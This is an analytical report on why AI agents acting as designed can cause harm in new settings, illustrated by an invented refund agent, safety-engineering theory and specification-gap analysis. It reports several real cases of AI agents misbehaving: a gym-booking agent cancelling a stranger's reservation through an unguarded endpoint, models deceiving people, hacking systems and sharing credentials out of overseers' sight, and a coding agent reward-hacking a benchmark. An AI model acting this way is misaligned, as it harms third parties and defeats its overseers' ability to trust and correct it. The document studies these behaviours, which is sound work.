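# AI agents that work as designed and still cause harm in new settings

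## The risk, the people involved and the terms

An AI agent can do what its makers built it to do and still cause harm that nobody planned, because a business has put it to work under conditions they did not have in mind. The agent follows its instructions, no part of it breaks, and nobody attacks it. The stakes are practical because current agents, according to *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), use real accounts and credentials to browse the web, buy things, write and deploy code, send email and move money.

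Classifications of AI harm already have a place for this risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, uses "accidental" for any harm that nobody intended, and the word does not imply that every component malfunctions. A system can carry out its task effectively and bring about the very consequences its designers were trying to avoid. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harms by the intent of the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. A malicious operator deploys an agent in order to do damage. A benign operator does damage by describing the task badly, configuring the agent badly or giving it too wide a scope. (The benign category is broader than the risk at issue here, since it also takes in agents that misread their goal and agents that an outsider has manipulated.)

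Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* recounts a case from September 2026. Muse, an agent made by Meta, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the tech reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer, but later realised he had set the permission to "Always" himself. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer permission prompt. The price display also had an error, but the sale could have happened without any fault, because Muse had permission to accept offers.

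### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as IMDA, a Singapore regulator, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The most useful definition for this report comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. It describes a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model, which is a program trained to produce text, does the planning. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in as new input, and this loop continues until the task is done. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves a step. Further software, called the scaffold, connects the model to tools, memory and outside services. In the study,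 "plans" means that the system produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person, and the study makes no claim about human-like understanding.

A chatbot lacks most of this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes chatbots as simple question-and-answer machines and contrasts them with products that run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens, whereas an agent acts on its own output. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the human steps away, even if the human has gone to sleep.

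Agents are harder to distinguish from fixed programs, because plenty of older automation also runs in a loop. Reid and colleagues count chess engines and rule-based automation as agents of a narrower sort. What's new about language-model agents is their generality. A programmer writes a branch of a fixed program for each case, and a case without a branch tends to end in an error message or a rejected form. A language-model agent given the same case will usually produce some plan and carry it out. Raghavan and Schneier write that ordinary software fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, while agents increasingly fail by continuing on a course nobody wanted. The distinction is somewhat less clear in business, since most company deployments combine fixed rules with a degree of autonomy, according to IMDA.

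### An invented case: the refund agent

In this invented case, a kitchen goods retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. The retailer has instructed it to refund any item reported defective within 30 days, up to the order's value. The agent can look up orders, pay refunds and write to customers.

A household customer writes that a $40 kettle leaks. The model requests the order record, and the harness runs the query and returns the date and price. The order is 12 days old, so the model then requests a $40 refund, which the harness passes to the payment system. Once the payment system confirms the refund, the agent writes to the customer and the loop ends. This works well for a year. Some customers no doubt report faults that aren't there, but each mistaken refund costs about $40, and the retailer accepts that in exchange for fast service.

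Then the retailer switches the agent on for wholesale accounts. A buyer who paid $15,000 for 500 kettles opens a few cartons, finds four that leak, and reports the batch as defective. The report is honest, it arrives on day 20, and the refund would not exceed the order's value, so the agent refunds $15,000. Nobody tests the other 496 kettles. The retailer's wholesale staff had always settled such claims by checking a sample and crediting the faulty share. Nobody had written that practice into the agent's instructions, which were meant for household customers, for whom it would have made no sense.

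The instruction, the model and the tools were the same for the single kettle and the batch. The refund limit was also the same, but under "up to the order's value" a household refund stays small while a wholesale refund can reach five figures.

The retailer's decision is an ordinary one. In *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (2025), BCG, a consultancy, describes how organisations with a successful agent of limited scope give it more autonomy or new capabilities as what seems a natural next step, and warns that such upgrades may not trigger a comprehensive review. The invented retailer did even less than that when it added customers, which looks more like a sales decision than a software change.

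An agent that pays refunds unsupervised has more autonomy than most of the agents companies were running by the middle of 2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly limited their customer-facing agents to answering queries from a handbook of standard procedures or extracting information from documents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also suggests that agents like the refund agent are uncommon. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool) that customers made through Anthropic's public interface, software engineering accounted for nearly half, while customer service and e-commerce accounted for no more than a few per cent each. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are a rough guide, because they cover a single supplier in late 2025 and early 2026 and Anthropic's own model classified the calls.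 They do suggest that evidence from settings such as refund desks will be scarce for some time, and that much of the existing evidence comes from programming.

### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties shape what an agent does. The developer trains the model or builds the agent from it, the deployer puts the agent into use in an organisation, and the user gives it a task. In the invented case, the company that trained the language model and the supplier that built the refund agent on it are both developers. The retailer is the deployer, and the customer who reports a fault is the user. IMDA lists more roles, with separate ones for providers of platforms, tools and finished applications, and notes that one organisation may have several. A retailer that built its own agent, for example, would be both developer and deployer.

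None of them has complete information about the agent and its use. Developers know the model but surprisingly little about where it is used. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably tell which of the separate requests to its public interface belong to the same run of an agent. When a customer's agent orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot determine whether the trade is real or simulated. A person may also review the agent's work later without the model's developer knowing. The supplier of a finished agent is closer to the customer's business, and Reid and colleagues mention suppliers whose engineers tailor the agent from inside the customer's organisation. This helps when the agent is installed but does little when the customer makes a decision about wholesale accounts a year later.

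The retailer, as deployer, knows its customers, contracts and margins, but it may have bought the agent precisely because it lacks technical staff. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers are hard to observe and control, and that a deployer may struggle to establish what information they draw on or infer from conversations. The deployer's knowledge is also split between teams. The wholesale staff know how to settle a claim for a faulty batch, but the product team that wrote the refund instruction may never have met them.

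Users know what they want but often have a poor idea of what the agent can do. IMDA recommends, as a baseline, that deployers tell users which actions an agent can take, which data it can reach, and what the users' own responsibilities are. The keyboard sale suggests that telling users may not be enough, since Robb could see a permission setting and still misjudged what it covered. The wholesale buyer in the invented case might have worded the report more carefully if they had known that no person would read it before the money moved.

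The means of prevention are also spread across several parties. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that makes an unwanted purchase. The deployer could have blocked it from acting without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let it make purchases. Both measures depend on someone suspecting the problem beforehand. Anthropic concludes from its data that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy an agent exercises in practice, which is why tests before release cannot fully characterise it.

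### Intent, specification and setting

Intent is what the people entitled to judge the agent's behaviour want from it, whether or not they have said so. The specification consists of the recorded requirements for the agent's behaviour and the recorded assumptions about where it will work. For the refund agent, the recorded requirement is the instruction about defective items. The assumption, which may not have been recorded, is that reports come from households and concern single items.

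This vocabulary adapts that of Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). They distinguish a requirement gap, between the recorded requirements and the intent, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one ("model" here does not mean a language model). They point out that intent has no authoritative written form, because any statement of it is already part of the requirements and may be a poor copy. They write about software produced by coding agents, so applying their terms to an agent's own conduct stretches them a little. This seems fair, since they do the same in passing when they note that a firm may recognise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

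The setting is the real environment in business terms: the customers, data, rules, connected systems and volumes an agent works with. The retailer's move to wholesale changed its customers, the customary rules for settling claims and the size of a typical order. The order database and the payment system stayed the same, so there was no technical sign that the agent was in a new setting.

### The argument in six premises

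1. **Harm needs no malfunction, attack or deceit.** The refund agent worked, the buyer was honest, and the retailer still lost money it had no reason to pay.
2. **No specification records everything people want or every condition the agent will meet.** Raghavan and Schneier use King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could not have listed in advance all the restrictions on his wish.
3. **A new setting brings the unrecorded conditions into play.** Whether one report could cover a whole batch made no difference to anybody until the agent met wholesale buyers.
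4. **Authority enlarges the harm.** Had the agent only drafted refunds for a clerk to release, the same reading of the same report could have cost a minute of the clerk's time. The authority that counts is what the agent's access in fact allows, which can exceed what the deployer meant to grant.
5. **Interaction adds harms that no single agent shows.** IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each does its own job, and the customer gets a promise followed by a refusal.
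6. **Creators cannot foresee all of this.** IMDA accepts that nobody can anticipate every risk of an agent upfront, and for that reason recommends gradual release with continuous monitoring.

The premise that specifications are incomplete is close to a truism and proves little by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that incompleteness does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The refund instruction, for example, was just as incomplete during the year it worked well. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premises about setting and authority, which are also the ones that evidence from real deployments can support or undermine.

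The premise about foresight is only that creators cannot foresee everything. They may still have been able to foresee a great deal, and a single conversation with the wholesale staff would probably have turned up the batch problem. The premise's importance depends on how much would remain unforeseen after a careful developer and a careful deployer had asked every question they could reasonably be expected to ask. Even if all six premises hold, it does not follow that such harms could reach the scale of a catastrophe. A retailer that loses $15,000 notices, complains to its supplier and changes the instruction. The losses would become catastrophic only if something kept that correction from happening in time or made the first loss too large to recover from.

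## What it means for an agent to act as designed

Safety engineers knew long before AI agents existed that a machine can cause harm even when all its parts work. The best-known theory of such accidents comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) applies systems thinking to safety.

### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (2009), which builds on her work, defines reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified behavioural requirements, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unacceptable loss. Because safety is a property of the whole system, a component can meet its requirements every time and still contribute to an accident. The paper distinguishes component failure accidents,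 which result from a failed part, from system accidents, which result from interactions between parts.

The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched on 3 January 1999 to land near Mars's south pole and dig for water ice. It arrived on 3 December, and NASA received no signal from it after the initial phase of its descent.

The lander descended on engines that had to shut down within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or it risked tipping over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage on contact with the surface. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs moved out from their stowed position during the descent. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, which analysed the code, the software treated two successive positive readings as a touchdown, so a false signal of more than 10 milliseconds could register as one. In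 later tests on a similar lander, five of six false signals lasted longer than that. The software never cleared a recorded touchdown, but it did not act on the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. It then shut down the engines because a touchdown was already recorded, and the lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

This account is a reconstruction. In University of Toronto lecture slides, Easterbrook (2001) calls early engine shutdown the most likely of several possible causes and notes that a lack of data hampered the investigation.

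Whether the lander's software met its specification is also less clear than the usual retelling suggests. *A Hazard Analysis Technique for Additive Manufacturing* (2017) uses the lander as an example of software doing what it was designed to do. Colyer (2017), in *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, a summary of a paper by Leveson, writes that the software requirements did not mention the false signals. According to Dr. Dobb's, the software had to ignore them, but the written requirement did not specifically describe them and the programmers did not properly account for them. In both accounts, somebody knew about the signals, but that knowledge did not reach the programmers in a usable form. Similarly, knowledge of how the wholesale staff settled batch claims did not reach the refund agent. Testing could have exposed the lander's problem, but the investigating board found that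 nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

Leveson's general model of accidents is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes it as a hierarchy of control that includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Each controller acts on the parts below it and receives feedback from them. An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a constraint on which safety depends. (Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance starts from the same picture.)

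For the refund agent, the constraint is that the retailer pays only for faulty goods. Wholesale staff used to enforce it by checking samples, but the retailer did not replace those checks when it extended the agent to wholesale. No part of the system was broken, but the agent's feedback was too limited to help, because the payment system confirmed only that the money had moved and not whether the goods were faulty.

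A change of setting can have the same effect on much older software. Colyer traces the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket to specification and design errors in guidance software reused from the Ariane 4. *A Hazard Analysis Technique* points out that switching to a backup copy of the same software does not help in such an accident.

### The car industry's standard for hazards without faults

The car industry has written this idea into a safety standard. According to *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), functional safety covers failures and malfunctions, cybersecurity covers external attacks, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers technical shortcomings and human misuse. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives that standard's definition of "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk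 due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies of the intended function or its implementation.

A functional insufficiency can lie in a system's specification or in its performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes an insufficient specification as one that is possibly incomplete and contributes to hazardous behaviour. An insufficiency of performance is a technical limit, such as the short range of a front radar. Either kind causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is an external circumstance, such as the weather or the state of the road. The SOTIF standard also calls the specific conditions under which a system is designed to function its operational design domain.

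In these terms, the refund agent's insufficiency of specification is the missing rule about samples, and the triggering condition is an honest report about a whole batch. If the retailer had written down an operational design domain, it would have been household accounts.

ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios into a grid, according to whether the people doing the analysis know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. With the refund agent in place of a car, and money in place of injury, the grid could look like this:

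| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A household customer reports one leaking kettle | A household customer mistakes limescale for a defect, and the retailer absorbs a $40 refund |
| **Unknown** | A customer writes in a language nobody tested, and the refund comes out right | A wholesale buyer opens a few cartons and reports all 500 kettles |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the manufacturer must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The paper also warns that the size of each area in the grid represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could therefore find nine out of ten unknown hazards and still miss the one that poses the greatest risk.

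Whether something counts as "unknown" depends on who does the analysis, and the wholesale staff would have put the batch claim in the known row. The statistical part of the procedure transfers badly to agents, because a carmaker can collect data from a whole fleet on public roads, while a retailer opening wholesale accounts for the first time has no comparable record. Leveson would probably doubt even the carmaker's figures, since *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes to her the view that probability is unknowable.

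ISO 21448 is also broader than what "acting as designed" should mean for an agent. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that insufficiencies of AI components fall explicitly within the standard's scope. A model that often misreads long order records would therefore count as insufficient, just as a short-range radar would. But a retailer whose agent misreads orders has bought a poor agent, and would have the same complaint in any setting.

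### A test with four conditions

A narrower version for agents needs four conditions. An agent that caused harm was acting as designed if all of them hold:

1. No component was faulty. The model read its input correctly, and the harness and the tools did what they were supposed to do.
2. The agent's behaviour stayed within its recorded instructions, including any recorded limits on its tools.
3. Nobody attacked the agent, and no user was trying to do damage with it.
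4. The people responsible for the agent accepted the same behaviour in the setting they built it for.

The refund agent meets all four conditions. The condition about acceptance is the most informative because it ties the harm to the change of setting, but it depends on how one describes "the same behaviour". The agent had never paid $15,000 to a household, but it had often refunded the full value of an order based on an honest report, and the retailer accepted this. The description has to be one the deployer would recognise as its own rule, and it has to include the effects on other people. Otherwise it could be so broad that nearly any behaviour meets the condition ("the agent used its tools") or so narrow that none does ("the agent refunded this batch of kettles").

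The conditions separate this risk from six others, which the refund agent could also show:

| Kind of harm | What it might look like | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The payment tool pays every refund twice | No component fault |
| Invented fact | The agent tells a customer about a five-year warranty that does not exist | No component fault |
| Specification gaming | Told to keep the number of open complaints low, the agent closes complaints without answering them | Acceptance in the original setting |
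| Goal wrongly generalised from training | The agent refunds an item on day 45 because training taught it to end conversations with a satisfied customer | Recorded instructions |
| Deliberate deception | The agent pays a refund it should have refused and logs a false reason | Recorded instructions |
| Misuse | A fraudster reports faults in goods that work | No attacker or malicious user |

Some of these distinctions are clearer than others. Misuse is fairly easy to exclude, even when the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an exploit in which testers acting as attackers used instructions in an email to extract sensitive user information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent. The paper defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. That definition is sensible for collecting reports,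 but it groups the email exploit with the batch refund.

Invented facts are more debatable, since one could say that a language model is working normally when it produces a plausible falsehood. They count as faults here because the retailer never accepted false answers from households or anyone else.

Specification gaming is even closer to the batch refund, because in both the agent satisfies the recorded requirement but misses the intent behind it. However, the retailer would have objected to unanswered complaints on the first day, while it had no objection to paying refunds on trust until the orders became large.

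Acting as designed is hardest to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose that one refund agent has learned to apply the refund rule and another has learned to satisfy whoever complains. Both pay the same household claims for a year, and both pay the wholesale buyer on day 20. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by their payments without a case in which the rule conflicts with satisfying the customer, such as a report on day 45. The test classifies behaviour, so an agent can pass it and still have learned the wrong goal.

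### The gym booking of August 2026

A case from Australia is harder to classify. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported what happened when a man known only as Andrew asked an agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude, tools and access to online services.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent first offered Andrew classes far beyond the gym's limit on advance booking. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the gym's website showed members the limit, but the booking system did not enforce it. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether there was a way to move up. The agent found that the system would cancel anyone's reservation without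 checking who had sent the request. It tried this on the first person on the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third.

Andrew asked the agent to undo this, and it could not. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it should have used a dry run instead of a live call. Andrew then had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw.

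Andrew's story calls for some caution because he works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism for that reason. It is also unclear which model the agent used. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, names it as Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that nobody had specified it.

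If the story is accurate, it can be read in two ways. One is that the agent served its user faithfully, since Andrew wanted classes and a better place in the queue and got both. None of the reports mentions an instruction that ruled out the method. The Next Web writes that the agent took the request much more literally than its owner intended, which would mean the problem was in the request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes the same pattern in dozens of breaches, in which people defined the objective and agents improvised the means.

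On the other reading, the agent overreached by treating Andrew's question about whether he could move up as permission to act. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that he did not explicitly approve removing another person, and links the case to specification gaming. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure" in Information Age, because the agent discovered a flaw, exploited it and then escalated to the removal.

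The four conditions favour the second reading, at least for the cancellation. There was no attacker, and the broken part belonged to the gym's software, so the agent seems to have had no fault. Whether it stayed within its instructions depends on how much a question authorises. But it is hard to think of a setting in which users of a booking assistant had accepted that it cancels strangers' reservations. The complaint is that a stranger lost their place. The behaviour could be described more loosely as trying out the commands an interface offers, which is normal when programmers test their own systems, but that description omits the stranger's loss.

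The early bookings come closer to passing. Andrew had asked for classes, the system accepted the bookings, and no particular person is known to have lost a place. But the gym clearly wanted members to keep to its limit, and users would normally expect a booking assistant to follow the rules on the website.

### Agents that went against their users

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects cases less like the refund agent's. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number in August 2026. METR scores each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each axis has four tiers,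 based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier concerns the bounds of the task, and the highest concerns resistance to an active investigation or attempted shutdown. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs.

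The word "knowingly" keeps the refund agent off such a list. Its payment also went against what the retailer wanted, but nothing in its instructions or the order record indicated this. The gym agent would score for overreach but hardly at all for deception, since it told Andrew about the cancellation straight away. Even so, Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives the gym case as an example from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, all from posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers.

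In many of the publicised "rogue agent" cases, the agents did not act as designed. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. The model was very hard to redirect, even after Anthropic had told it that it was on the wrong path. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. According to Axios, they had been exchanging credentials and exploits on a message board that OpenAI did not know existed. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists deception, scheming and unauthorised acquisition of resources among the behaviours in these incidents. These cases matter a great deal, but they are poor evidence about agents that stay within their instructions.

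One of the least dramatic entries in the Associated Press timeline may come closest to showing an agent acting as designed. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in its form with a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Filling in a form with made-up details is harmless on most pages, and the assignment more or less called for it. If Anthropic had accepted made-up details on other pages, the difference here was the page. But Anthropic treated the episode as misbehaviour by the model and said it was changing its training.

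Larger collections do not show how common such cases are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports, which a language model sorted under fourteen labels. The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43.4% of reports, while unauthorised access accounts for 6.6%. Some overeager agents may well have stayed within their instructions, but no label indicates whether the same conduct had been acceptable in an earlier setting.

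### Whether anyone designs a model's behaviour

The test assumes that an agent has a design, and one might doubt that. Engineers wrote the lander's code line by line, but a language model's behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text. If no one designed that behaviour, "as designed" seems to mean nothing.

Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, gives this worry a technical basis. He argues that a language model learns to guess missing words, so it tends to produce plausible output, which often differs from what people would think right. Developers try to correct this with further training (post-training), which he thinks works reasonably well for a chatbot's tone but is much too crude to instil a complicated sense of human norms. An agent's harness then carries out whatever plausible plan the model produces. A junior engineer who had to break into a test server would understand that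 stealing the answers defeats the exercise, but for a language model, a plan to steal them may be as plausible an output as any other. Newport concludes that such agents will inevitably act erratically. If he is right, one could say either that no action of an agent is as designed or that every action is, since the model was built to produce plausible text.

We can judge whether an agent acted as designed by comparing what it did with the design decisions people made at three points. The developer trains the model with certain aims, such as that it should refuse to break into other people's systems. The deployer configures the agent by choosing its instructions, tools and spending limits, and the points at which a person must approve a step. The user makes a request. We can make these comparisons even if nobody designed the individual outputs, just as a brewery can tell whether a batch of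 beer came out as intended without having designed the yeast.

Whether the refund agent acted as designed depends mostly on how the deployer configured it. The payment to the wholesale buyer follows from the retailer's rule and refund limit, regardless of where the model's behaviour came from.

The distinction also helps explain why readers disagree about the gym case. Andrew had set up the agent himself, so he was both deployer and user, and his request was loose enough to cover what the agent did. But Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually reject that kind of behaviour, which suggests that their developers train against it. So the agent could have stayed within Andrew's request and still not have behaved as its developer intended.

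Newport's argument still has some force when an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. A year of acceptable refunds is weaker evidence about a model that might have acted differently each time. The retailer could partly check this by submitting the same batch claim to the agent a hundred times in a test environment. If the agent paid in nearly every run, the instruction and the limit would explain the payment. If it paid in three runs and asked for a sample in the other ninety-seven, the $15,000 would be due more to the model's erratic behaviour than to the move into wholesale.

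## The gap between what is specified and what is wanted

If the refund agent pays the wholesale buyer in nearly every test run, the cause is what the retailer wrote down and what it left out. Krentsel and colleagues use six symbols to distinguish the requirement gap from the model gap.

### Six symbols and one condition

In the process they describe, a developer or a coding agent writes a version of a program, an evaluator checks it, and the writer keeps revising until the evaluator accepts it. The loop stops when

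E(P, R, M) = pass

The three symbols in the brackets, the evaluator, and two things outside the loop have these meanings:

- P is the implementation, meaning the code and its configuration.
- R is the recorded requirements, for example a product document or a list of acceptance criteria.
- M is the environment model, meaning the conditions people assume when they interpret the evaluator's verdict, such as the type of machine, the likely failures and the typical workload. Sometimes nobody writes M down, and it exists only as an assumption built into the tests.
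- E is the evaluator, which could be a set of tests, a code review or a mathematical proof. It returns a verdict and some feedback.
- I is the intent behind the requirements.
- W is the real world in which the program runs.

The loop changes P and holds R, M and E fixed. The condition uses R in place of I and M in place of W, so a pass is meaningful only to the extent that R matches I and M matches W.

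### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the evaluator is an error-free, machine-checked proof that P satisfies R in every situation M allows. The people responsible want to know whether P will do what they want in every situation it encounters in W. To conclude from the proof that it will, they need two more premises, that M allows every situation that will matter in W and that everything R permits is acceptable under I.

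Sets make this easier to see. Let R and I stand for the behaviour each permits, B(M) for everything P might do in the situations M allows, and B(W) for everything it might do in the real world. The conclusion people want is that B(W) lies inside I, and it follows from a chain of three inclusions:

B(W) ⊆ B(M) ⊆ R ⊆ I

The proof establishes only the middle inclusion, M ⊆ R. If M leaves out a condition that matters, I ⊆ M can fail, which is called the model gap. The requirement gap occurs when R permits something people would reject, so that R ⊆ W fails. A more careful proof would not close either gap, because neither I nor W appears in it.

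A requirement gap also exists when R forbids behaviour that people would have welcomed, because Krentsel and colleagues count the gap as closed only if R permits exactly what the people responsible would accept. A refund agent that could never pay more than $20 would have a large requirement gap, but it would annoy customers rather than pay $15,000 for untested kettles.

The evaluation gap, by contrast, lies inside the loop. It arises when E accepts a program that violates R in a situation M allows, usually because the tests cover only some of those situations. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. For a fixed R and M, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including an operating-system kernel.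 Nobody has a comparable proof about the behaviour of a large language model, so in practice whoever deploys an agent faces all three gaps.

The gaps can occur separately. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that was meant to balance work among the parts of an AI model and improved its score by giving some parts no work. They can explain this without a model gap, because the requirement did not include keeping every part in use.

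### The store that kept no data

Their main example comes from an earlier project, which *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. The team built Jitskit, a group of agents that plan, write and test key-value stores to order. A key-value store is a simple database in which a program saves a value under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it. The order consists of three "cards", one for the required properties (R in the symbols above), one for the hardware and one for the expected workload (both M). The basic check was that reading a key must return the last value written to it.

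After about twelve rounds without progress, Jitskit, an agent building a key-value store, reported a roughly sixfold jump in throughput on a standard benchmark. A human reviewer was surprised, read the code, and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed instead of using real data. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The values were always correct, so the store passed every correctness check, but it would have been useless for storing real data.

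The speed came from fitting everything into memory. A sample order in the paper, which may not be the one for this run, has 250 million keys with values of 100 bytes each and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values alone would take up 25 GB, so a store that kept the actual values would have to put most of them on disk, while the seeds would take up 4 GB.

Both gaps were open. R did not require the store to preserve whatever its clients supply, and M contained predictable values where W contains arbitrary ones. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking, which they define as a wrongly accepted program that the loop selected because exploiting one of the gaps raised its score. Unpredictable test values would have defeated this trick, but the storage requirement would still have been missing. If the team had added the requirement but kept the old values, the tests could not have detected a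 violation.

Another of Jitskit's shortcuts depended on M alone. In a recording of traffic from Meta, the keys happened to be whole numbers with hardly any gaps between them. The agent left out the hash function, which normally turns arbitrary keys into storage positions, and used the numbers themselves as positions. This was faster, but with text keys the store would have silently returned wrong results. Liu and colleagues add that if a customer's keys really do look like this, the right response is to write that on the workload card, which makes the shortcut a legitimate specialisation.

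### An adder with nothing missing

Krentsel and colleagues also give an example in which people can certify that both gaps are closed. An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum modulo 256, so 200 and 100 give 44. R can state this rule exactly, and M can include all 65,536 possible input pairs along with the laws of Boolean logic. If people want only the correct sum, both R and M are complete.

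The adder example depends on reducing intent to a single property. Anyone who buys a real adder also cares about its speed, power consumption and heat tolerance, and each of these means extending R and M, which brings new gaps. The retailer could make the same reduction on paper by declaring that it wants the agent to refund every report within 30 days and nothing else. That would close the requirement gap by definition, but the retailer would still have paid $15,000 for a batch nobody had tested.

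### The refund agent in the same terms

For the refund agent, the six symbols stand for the following (the trial before launch is a new detail):

| Symbol | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| R | Refund any item reported defective within 30 days, up to the order's value |
| M | Reports come from households and concern single items, so a mistaken refund costs about $40 |
| I | Repay customers promptly for faulty goods; for a batch, check a sample and credit the faulty share |
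| W | Households and also wholesale buyers, whose one report may cover 500 kettles |
| P | The language model, harness, tools and instruction |
| E | A trial on 200 old household claims |

The requirement gap is that R allows full payment for untested goods, which the wholesale staff would never have accepted. The model gap is that M contains only single items. Each kettle in the batch cost $30, so if only the four leaking ones were faulty, a fair credit would have been $120.

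Here, too, fixing only one gap is not enough. Suppose the retailer adds wholesale orders to its trial but leaves the instruction unchanged. The agent refunds a whole batch and passes the trial because the instruction permits the refund. Or suppose the retailer adds a rule about samples but tests it only on household claims. The rule never applies, so the retailer doesn't learn whether the agent can follow it.

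In the key-value store case, Jitskit found the gap while searching for a higher score. Nobody optimised the refund agent against a score. It had followed the same rule for a year, and the gap came to matter when its customers changed. Krentsel and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program for a graphics processor passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. Neither the evaluator that accepted that program nor the retailer's trial of the refund agent made a mistake.

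Inspection is also less likely to help. The reviewer could find the generator by reading the store's code. The refund instruction, however, is both the requirement and part of the implementation, because the language model processes it anew for each claim. Reviewers therefore have no finished program to inspect between the rule and the payment.

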